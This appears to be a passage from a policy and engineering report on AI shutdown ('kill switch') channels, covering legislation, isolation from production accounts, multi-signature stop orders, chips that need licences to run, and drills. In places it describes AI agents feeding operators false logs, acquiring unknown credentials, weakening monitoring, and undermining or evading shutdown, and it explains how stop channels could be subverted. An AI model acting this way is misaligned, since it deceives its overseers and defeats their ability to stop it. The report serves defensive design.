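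A human attacker with an administrator's account could change the passwords on the servers that run an AI and lock out its controllers, so a company has reason to prepare for this lockout whatever it thinks of rogue AI. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine a rogue AI doing this in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), but they regard such science fiction as a bad basis for policy.

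### Where to apply a stop

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks it acts through. At each level, one or more "intervention owners" have technical control and can carry out an order. They may be companies other than the model's developer. If a developer rents its servers, for example, a cloud company controls the machines and perhaps another company controls the building.

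An intervention can be narrow or broad at any level. On the network, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, the operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions usually disrupt more uninvolved people, so the CSET paper suggests identifying the least disruptive action that would work, who can carry it out, how to contact them, and how to verify the result. If a customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking the account may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a test environment, several owners may have to act together.

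Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise last:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
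| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be found or is compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and hosting sites | Many companies must act, one missed connection matters, and the legal powers are doubtful |
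| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The Brown paper illustrates this with an imaginary mid-sized company that licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. The company controls both but notices nothing, because the agent gives it false logs.

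The paper also warns that an AI system might compromise the IT systems that would carry a shutdown order. The 0.0125% chance that three independent paths all fail wouldn't apply if the paths shared a login server that the AI system controlled.

Cutting the power avoids the developer's IT, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough, and that the realistic route to a forced shutdown is through the courts. Backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The paper covers US legal authority and leaves out controls on the model itself, so it doesn't show that a developer's own stop channel would fail, but it does suggest that cutting grid power is a poor substitute for one.

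None of these steps works well if the system can set up copies of itself elsewhere faster than people can find them. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many places.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems. No existing rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, according to the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

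The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would require these companies to be able to:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model
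- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance through an audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic review, because a compromised system could report that it had halted while still running. An on-site inspector would be harder to mislead than one relying on data from that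 system.

The bill as introduced does not require anyone to protect the shutdown capability from attackers, and it includes no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. It counts sabotage of a shutdown instruction as a covered incident, which allows the Secretary to order a shutdown. But the company receiving that order might be unable to carry it out, because the sabotage could have disabled its means of shutting down.

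A regulator could argue that a company doesn't "maintain" a capability if anyone can disable it. CISA would write the binding rules and publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, and it already has plenty of advice on protecting management planes. So CISA may close the gap later, but Congress would be leaving that to the agency. The bill also forgives a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a fault found in a drill, but it might also excuse a switch that failed in an emergency.

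Without a procedure for checking orders, companies could make expensive mistakes. A company that disobeys a genuine order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, and asking the department to reconsider doesn't suspend the order. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so it would have good reason to obey a convincing forgery before checking whether it was genuine. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would lose more revenue from each day of a shutdown than the maximum fine, and might be tempted to delay even a genuine order.

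The department would also have to consider requiring milder responses, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. These could spare users a complete shutdown, but each one adds a command to the channel. If the channel can move users to an earlier version, an attacker who takes over the channel could bring back one with known weaknesses.

The bill has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

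### California's proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down promptly and fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom revived parts of it two years later.

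The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. As CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes, the order doesn't itself require a switch. The order also doesn't address how to secure a switch or authenticate the commands sent to it.

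Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state's power would apply when a company refuses to act, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The House bill allows 15 days, by which time an order to stop could be too late.

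The governor's summary lists no duty to protect the switch or authenticate orders. Independent verification would improve on the House bill, but its value depends on what the verifier tests. If an authorised employee presses the switch and the model halts, the test shows that a valid order works. The verifier also has to try to halt the model without authority to find out whether an invalid order would work.

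These proposals are not yet law either. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This is a technical problem as well as a legal one, because engineers can't build a channel that rejects invalid orders until somebody decides which orders are valid. Colgan and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both criticisms seem fair. The House bill names the official who may give an order but doesn't explain how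 a company would recognise a genuine one.

### The case for isolation

A company could build its stop channel with the accounts and tools it already uses to run its production systems, the live systems that serve the model to users. The argument for a separate channel has three premises:

1. A company most needs the channel when it can't trust its production systems.
2. AI agents increasingly administer those systems.
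3. Anyone who takes over a production account can disable whatever that account can change.

If these claims are true, a stop channel that production accounts can change may fail in the emergency it was meant for, and the AI system that needs stopping may control one of those accounts.

**A company most needs the stop channel when it can't trust its production systems.** These are the worst incidents, though not the most frequent, and they are enough to justify an isolated channel. The company should also keep its ordinary controls, because many stops will be routine. If a customer uses a model for fraud, for example, staff can suspend the account with their usual tools, which may be faster than using a channel they seldom touch.

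Cutting off access to the model's interface works when the danger comes from outside users. A model that receives no requests produces no answers, and the company can close the interface without touching the servers. But this doesn't necessarily stop an agent already running on the company's own servers, because it may not need the public interface. The House bill lists stopping inference and ending user access as separate abilities, presumably for this reason. The interface is also usually a production system, so an attacker with the right account could reopen it.

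Some companies might do better to spend the money on detecting problems sooner. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind AI capabilities. An isolated channel is useless if nobody realises it's needed. But companies with better detection still need a working stop channel, and their monitoring needs to be isolated too. If production accounts can alter the monitoring data, the people deciding whether to order a stop may see nothing wrong.

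**AI agents increasingly administer production systems.** The evidence for this premise is less direct. Lieu describes a general shift from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. Neither source shows how much administrative work agents now do at AI companies. During 2026, AI agents at several companies weakened monitoring or other security controls, and California's order cites such incidents among its reasons.

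A company could avoid much of the problem by never giving agents administrative rights. It would then lose much of the labour they save, and would need to be sure that no agent had obtained those rights in some other way. There would still be a case for isolation, because human attackers take over administrators' accounts too. If agents do have administrative rights, the system that needs stopping could itself hold one of these accounts.

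**Anyone who takes over a production account can disable whatever that account can change.** This is almost true by definition, since permission to change a setting normally includes permission to set it wrongly. A company could let production accounts test the stop channel but not alter it. This is a form of isolation, provided it also covers indirect routes. An account with no rights over the channel may still be able to change the login server, network filters or software updates that the channel depends on.

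If the company relies on detecting and reversing changes but checks only once a day, a change made at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, and an attacker who expects a stop can make the change minutes beforehand. The company also has to keep the system halted, because a stop achieves little if a production account can restart the servers a minute later.

No company can isolate the stop channel completely, because a stop order must eventually act on the machines that run the model. If the channel depends on a program in a server's main operating system, an agent that administers that system can remove the program. A baseboard management controller or a remote power switch is harder to interfere with from the operating system. The three premises therefore support denying production accounts access to any part of the channel they don't need, but they don't show that every cable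 and switch must be separate.

### Whether an isolated channel would still work

An isolated channel, like a break-glass account, can stop working without anyone noticing because people rarely use it. Ordinary production tools have the advantage that a fault usually disrupts someone's work the same day.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedures that lawmakers want to rely on. Suppose one essential part of the channel has a 10% chance each year of failing unnoticed. After three years without a test, it has about a 27% chance of being broken. If staff test it every month and repair any fault immediately, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is about 0.4%.

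Companies will be reluctant to halt a whole service every month to find this out. They could halt one group of servers at a time while the others serve its users. This tests most of the path, including the evidence that the machines have stopped, but it could miss a fault that appears only when the order goes to every server at once. An occasional full test during a planned outage would find more faults and show how long the service takes to restart.

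## Applying the five measures to an AI stop channel

A stop channel can work in every test and still be easy to take over, so it needs the same protections as other management planes. Nobody appears to have published a standard that applies all five measures to a stop channel. *The Law of Stop*, by law professor Oren Perez (2026), is probably the closest work. It surveys forty sets of AI rules and compares AI shutdowns with emergency stops on escalators, trains and chemical plants. The article is mostly about who should have authority to stop a system, but it also sets some technical conditions. The other requirements in this table are inferences from the breaches, outages and standards described earlier.

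| Measure | What the stop channel needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | AI agents and deployment accounts can't alter it | Perez for agents; inferred for deployment accounts |
| Out-of-band network | Orders reach power, network or server controllers without a production login | Inferred from the Facebook and Rogers outages |
| PAWs | People issue orders from dedicated consoles with no AI agents on them | Inferred from the rules for ordinary PAWs |
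| Just-in-time rights | A standing right to stop, but only temporary rights to restart or to widen a stop | Inferred; Perez asks only for set conditions for restarting |
| Zero trust | The channel checks every order, even when the identity provider is down | Perez for checking orders; inferred for the identity provider |

### Keeping AI agents out

A model's output does nothing until a program executes it. If a user asks a model to send an email, the model produces a request, and a program with access to the email account sends the message. Perez points out that people can halt this program by ordinary means, such as revoking its credentials or cutting its connections, whatever the model produces. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark for halting AI systems from outside, takes the same principle from industrial emergency stops, where the ability to halt a process comes from outside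 it. Perez also concludes from experiments that instructions and training can't reliably make a model accept a shutdown.

The channel should therefore pass the three separation tests against AI agents and against deployment accounts, which people and programs use to install models and start servers. No agent or deployment account should be able to connect to the channel's controllers, find its keys on a production machine or change its software. The software test may be the hardest to pass, because agents that write or review the channel's code can alter it before anyone installs it. The company could keep this code short, have people check every line, and sign the result with a key that no agent can use.

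Attackers target safety systems. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. According to Perez, investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The people who order a stop need PAWs without AI agents, because an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons can do whatever the administrator can. Software makers often add AI features to browsers and operating systems through ordinary updates, so the PAW's allow-list has to cover features as well as programs. As with other PAWs, the production system's device-management console must not manage these PAWs. Staff who want an AI system's help in diagnosing an incident can use it on a second computer and then enter the order on the PAW themselves.

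### Reaching the machines

A stop order has to reach something that can halt a server from outside its operating system. Each of the main options leaves a gap:

- A remote power switch stops everything connected to it, but a sudden power cut can corrupt the logs that investigators will need.
- A network switch or firewall can cut an agent off from other systems, but the agent keeps running on its own server.
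- A BMC can switch off a single server, but many BMCs have the security weaknesses described earlier.

A company could cut outside connections, copy the logs to a separate server and then switch off the power. It should set a time limit for the copying, since an attacker could otherwise slow the copying to delay the power cut. Chemical plants shut down in a planned sequence because an abrupt halt can cause an accident. Perez found no AI rule that specifies a shutdown sequence.

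An operator should be able to do all this without a production login, and the dependency check can test this. But a company that rents its servers may not control the power switches or BMCs. Perez therefore recommends agreeing, before the system goes into use, on a plan that binds everyone who would have to help stop it.

Relying on goodwill is riskier. When the Conficker worm spread from November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers formed a coalition to contain it. A participant said afterwards that the coalition couldn't force anyone to do anything "because they'd quit".

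### Rights to stop and rights to restart

Operators on duty should have a standing right to stop a limited part of the system, such as one group of servers, so that they don't have to wait for just-in-time rights in an emergency. Attackers could target this right at any time, but they could use it only to halt machines that staff can restart.

In some industries, more people can raise an alarm than can order a stop. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a safety shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge can order one. On many modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Having someone review alarms is useful because people misuse them. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018. An AI company could likewise let any employee call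 the operator on duty, and require that operator to record why they did or didn't order a stop.

Restarting should be harder than stopping, and should require a temporary right, a second person's approval and evidence that someone has fixed the problem. In aviation, for example, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. Perez found that no AI rule in force states who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

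An operator should also need a temporary right to widen a stop. To halt every server, for example, the operator would need several other people to sign the order.

### Checking an order when the identity provider is down

Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's. An agent shouldn't decide whether a stop order is genuine, because it might obey a false one or resist a valid one.

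A separate controller in each data centre could check orders without contacting the identity provider:

1. The operator writes an order on a PAW, stating the action, the servers it covers and a serial number.
2. The operator, and any colleagues whose approval the order needs, sign it with private keys stored in hardware.
3. The controller checks the signatures against a list of public keys that it stores locally.
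4. It checks that the signers have the right to stop those servers, and that nobody has used the serial number before. Otherwise, an attacker who recorded an old order could send it again.
5. It carries out the order and sends a record to a separate log server.

This check is less thorough than a full zero-trust check, because the controller can't verify that the PAW is healthy or detect unusual behaviour by the operator. The company could accept the weaker check for stops and require the full one for restarts. During an outage of the identity provider, operators could still stop the system but not restart it.

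An attacker who adds a key to the list of public keys can sign orders, so changing the list should require at least as many signatures as the most powerful order does.

### How many people should have to sign

Suppose five people hold keys that can halt the whole service. When the company needs them, each is reachable with probability 0.9. Over a year, attackers gain control of each person's key with probability 0.05. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are reachable is

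10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the chance that attackers control at least three keys. Other rules give these results:

| Signatures needed | A valid order gets through | Attackers can send a false order |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.003% |
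| Five of five | 59% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five signatures instead of one makes a takeover nearly 200 times less likely, and valid orders get through only about one percentage point less often. Requiring all five would block about two in five valid orders. Three is a sensible choice for halting a whole service, though two might be enough if staff can restart the service within minutes.

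Attackers can also use stolen keys to withhold signatures. If each key-holder is both reachable and free of attackers' control with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, a three-of-five order gets through 97.6% of the time. The company then fails to stop the system almost three times as often as the table implies.

A shared login system does more damage, because it breaks the calculation's assumption that the key-holders fail independently. Suppose all five sign through one identity provider that is down 2% of the time and that attackers have a 1% chance of gaining control of each year. A valid three-of-five order then gets through only 97.2% of the time, and the chance of a takeover rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would still leave about a 1% chance of a takeover, over 30,000 times the figure in the table, because attackers who control the identity provider can produce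 every signature.

The same problem arises if one console manages all five PAWs, or if the key-holders all rely on one phone carrier. Key-holders on the same work trip may also all be unreachable at once. The company should choose key-holders in different places and store their keys in hardware that works without a shared login.

### Chips that need a licence to run

The designs so far depend on a stop order reaching the machine. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. This design is meant mainly for stolen or diverted chips, which a stop order might not reach because they may be in unknown locations, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

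Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each performing a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuit, then adds to its stored allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops doing its task when none is left.

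An attacker can't reuse an old licence, because each one matches a single random number. Disabling a few blocks wouldn't help the attacker either, since the rest would still disrupt the computation. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

The authoriser is harder to protect. Petrie considers three threats outside the chip:

- If attackers steal the private key, they can issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to use the key together, keeping it in hardware security modules, and using different keys for different batches of chips.
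- If attackers destroy every copy of the key, the chips stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, along with hardware modules and physical security.
- If attackers cut the network, chips can't get new licences. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

More backups make the signing key harder to destroy but give thieves more places to steal it from. Dividing the key among five parties, any three of whom can sign, helps with both problems because attackers would have to steal three shares to use the key or destroy three to disable it.

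A licence system and an ordinary stop order fail in opposite ways:

| What attackers do | If the company sends stop orders | If chips need licences |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the signing key | They can cause a false stop | They can keep chips running |
| Destroy the signing key | Nobody can order a stop | All the chips eventually stop |
| Cut the network | The order doesn't arrive | The chips stop when their allowance runs out |

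No company can install this system soon. Petrie notes that designing new hardware usually takes years, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. A flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of hardware-based controls as low, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes. It rated readiness as high for data-centre controls, such as switches that turn off a data centre's chips. An AI company that wants a stop channel now should start with data-centre controls.

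### How long a licence should last

A chip with a three-day licence can work for up to three days without contact, but an authoriser who withholds renewal may also have to wait three days for the chip to stop. A shorter licence stops the chip sooner but makes it more likely to fail during an ordinary outage. If licences had travelled over Facebook's network, a one-hour licence would have run out during the Facebook outage, which lasted at least five hours. A three-day licence would have outlasted even the 26-hour outage at Rogers.

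If the owner waits until a licence has almost expired to renew it, an outage at that moment leaves the chip with almost no time. Topping it up every day keeps at least two days in reserve, but withholding renewal then takes at least two days to stop the chip. Petrie's allowance counts operations, not hours, so one that lasts three days at full load would last six at half load. The authoriser must also refuse to issue extra licences in advance, or an owner who expects a stop could build up a large allowance.

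Three days is too slow for some emergencies. The attackers who stole ConnectWise's credential tried more than 2,000 tenants in under three hours. Licences are therefore better as a backup, with a direct stop order for urgent cases.

A company could also use two levels of licence. A small authoriser inside each data centre would renew the chips' licences every five minutes over dedicated cables, and would need a three-day licence of its own from outside. Staff could halt the chips within about five minutes by switching off the local authoriser, and the chips could keep running for days if the outside connection broke. But attackers who took over the local authoriser could keep the chips running for up to three days.

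### Stopping or running on when contact is lost

Any stop channel needs a rule for what happens when contact is lost, whether or not it uses licences. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules included one for train drivers. Railway crews clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the driver of a following train, and a driver who heard the explosion but saw no further signal had to treat the lack of a signal as a danger signal. Perez notes that many chemical plants follow a similar principle, in which a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state.

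If an AI system stops when it loses the signal, an attacker can't block a stop by cutting the connection. But any cut, whether deliberate or accidental, then causes a false stop. If the system keeps running instead, a cut won't cause a false stop, but an attacker can block a real stop by cutting the connection.

A company can decide whether to stop the AI on loss of signal by comparing the cost of false stops with the damage the rule would prevent. Suppose the connection fails for longer than the permitted delay four times a year, and each resulting halt costs $1 million. The rule then costs $4 million a year. If failing to stop a dangerous system would cause $1 billion in damage, the rule is worth its cost when it lowers the annual chance of that failure by at least 0.4 percentage points. A second independent connection would reduce false stops and make the rule easier to justify.

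The answer also depends on what the system does. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of AI safety research priorities, notes that a shutdown may have to pass critical tasks, such as driving, to another system. A model that helps run a hospital needs a replacement ready before it stops, while one that answers homework questions does not.

A company could also reduce what the system can do in stages before halting it. After one minute without contact, the controller could revoke the agents' administrative credentials. After ten minutes, it could block new tasks, and after an hour it could stop the servers. The AI system would lose its most dangerous powers first, and losing administrative help for a few minutes shouldn't seriously harm most customers.

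### Limiting how far and how fast a stop spreads

Operators can stop part of a service only if the company has built a way to do so in advance. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. A stop channel should have stops prepared at several scopes, such as one customer, one group of servers, one data centre and the whole service.

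A rate limit can keep one stolen key from halting everything. Suppose the company divides 10,000 servers into ten groups, and the controllers let operators halt one group every ten minutes without further approval. An attacker with an operator's key would need 90 minutes to halt all ten groups, which should give the company time to revoke the key. Three of the five key-holders could lift the limit in a real emergency. The limit has to apply to all operators' keys together, or an attacker with ten keys could halt all ten groups at once. The controllers should enforce the limit themselves, since an attacker may control the console.

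Gradual stops are risky if the company has lost control of the AI system. While operators halt one of ten groups, the system could use its administrative rights in the other nine to interfere with the shutdown, so the key-holders should halt every group at once. Gradual stops are better when a customer misuses the system, or when staff don't yet understand a suspicious event.

### Confirming that the system has stopped

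When a stop order goes to thousands of machines, a few will almost certainly fail to stop. If each of 10,000 servers has a 99.9% chance of stopping, an average of ten keep running. The chance that every server stops is less than 0.01%, assuming the failures are independent. The channel therefore has to show which servers haven't stopped, so that staff can cut their power or disconnect them.

To check that a server has halted, the company can compare the server's report with readings from separate power meters and with traffic records from network switches that production accounts can't alter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. Someone could therefore walk through the data centre and check a sample of servers.

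Chips that report their own state would need better protection than Petrie's security blocks, which only check signatures and need no secrets. To prove that a report is genuine, a chip must sign it with a private key. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of this key as the main security problem for chips that report their location. A thief could also use a stolen key to report that a running chip had stopped.

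Some of the AI system's work may continue after the servers stop. If operators stop the model, the program that uses it may carry out instructions it has already received. If they stop the program instead, other programs can still use the model. Neither action recalls an email or reverses a payment. Staff need to cancel scheduled tasks at each place where the system was working, and list the changes that somebody must reverse by hand.

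The system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 a crew left an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters shut the locomotive down while dealing with a small fire. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. A stop that depends on a program constantly blocking restarts could fail similarly if the program's server lost power. Remote power switches should stay off after an outage until someone with restart rights turns them on. Petrie's chips do this, because their allowance returns to zero whenever they lose power.

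The person who orders a stop should get quick confirmation that the order has arrived, even if the halt takes longer. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An operator who gets no confirmation might also try something more drastic, such as cutting power to the whole building.

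### Drills

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch can work when a system has clear boundaries and people have tested the procedures well. Halting one group of servers each month tests the equipment, but a company should also test the people and the conditions that would make a stop difficult.

To test whether its key-holders are reachable 90% of the time, a company could call all five at random hours on twenty occasions. If they answered 82 of the 100 calls, a three-of-five order would get through only 95.6% of the time, and valid orders would fail about five times as often as planned. The company should also note which people miss the same calls, since this would show that their absences aren't independent.

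Other drills could include:

- sending a stop order while the identity provider is switched off
- sending an order with too few signatures, which the controllers should refuse
- disconnecting a test group to check that it follows the rule for lost contact
- trying to restart stopped servers from a production account
- timing a full restart, so that key-holders know what a false stop would cost

People also need practice in deciding to stop. In February 2026 an escalator at a Boston-area station trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. One later case doesn't prove the campaign worked, but in the first case having a button wasn't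 enough. Trained professionals hesitate too. Perez cites research showing that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it.

Too many false alarms could make this worse. Before a fatal gas release at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, staff received alarms but blamed them on a long-standing fault. A company should tell staff when each drill has ended, and investigate every unexplained alarm as a possible real event.

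### The danger of mass disabling

The most serious objection to a central stop channel is that an attacker who takes it over could halt everything connected to it. The Kaseya and Stryker attacks show that this danger is real. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. Song and colleagues say that emergency procedures that don't create new weaknesses still need research.

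AI companies and their suppliers can already halt these systems through administrators' accounts, BMCs and power switches, and attackers would still have all of those routes if no protected channel were built. But a new channel adds another route unless the company also restricts the old ones. Whether building the channel is safer than not building it therefore depends on how well the company protects both the new channel and the old routes.

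A better answer is to keep the channels separate. If ten AI companies share one channel with the 0.12% annual chance of takeover from the three-of-five rule, attackers have that same chance of being able to halt all ten. If each company has its own independent channel with the same protection, the chance that attackers can halt at least one rises to about 1.2%, but the chance that they can halt all ten is almost zero. The average number of companies affected each year is the same in both cases, but separate channels are much safer for society because customers can switch to another company's model when one stops. However, if all ten channels use the same software, one flaw could expose them all.

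A channel that can only halt systems also makes recovery easier. After a false stop that leaves the model and its data intact, staff can restart the system once they have regained control of the channel. Recovery could still take days, which is too long for some customers. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, for example enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

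The opposite danger is failing to stop an AI system, which has evidently been common. In Perez's survey of past incidents, two language models independently coded reports of harm from AI systems, and in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents analysed, nobody stopped the system. But we can't tell from this figure how often attackers would misuse stop channels, because few such channels exist yet, and many of the incidents were far less serious than a worldwide shutdown.

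These replies are fairly convincing for a channel that one company builds for its own systems. They are weaker for a worldwide licensing system, in which destroying one authoriser's keys could permanently disable a large share of the world's AI chips. Petrie's separate keys for each batch would reduce that risk, provided the authoriser doesn't store them all in one place.

Companies may also buy their stop channels from a few suppliers instead of building them. If a supplier kept remote access to the controllers to install updates, it would have a vendor management plane over every customer's stop channel. An attacker who took over that plane could halt every customer's AI systems or prevent customers from stopping them. A customer should therefore hold its own signing keys, block the supplier's remote access, and test each update on one group of servers before installing it on the rest.
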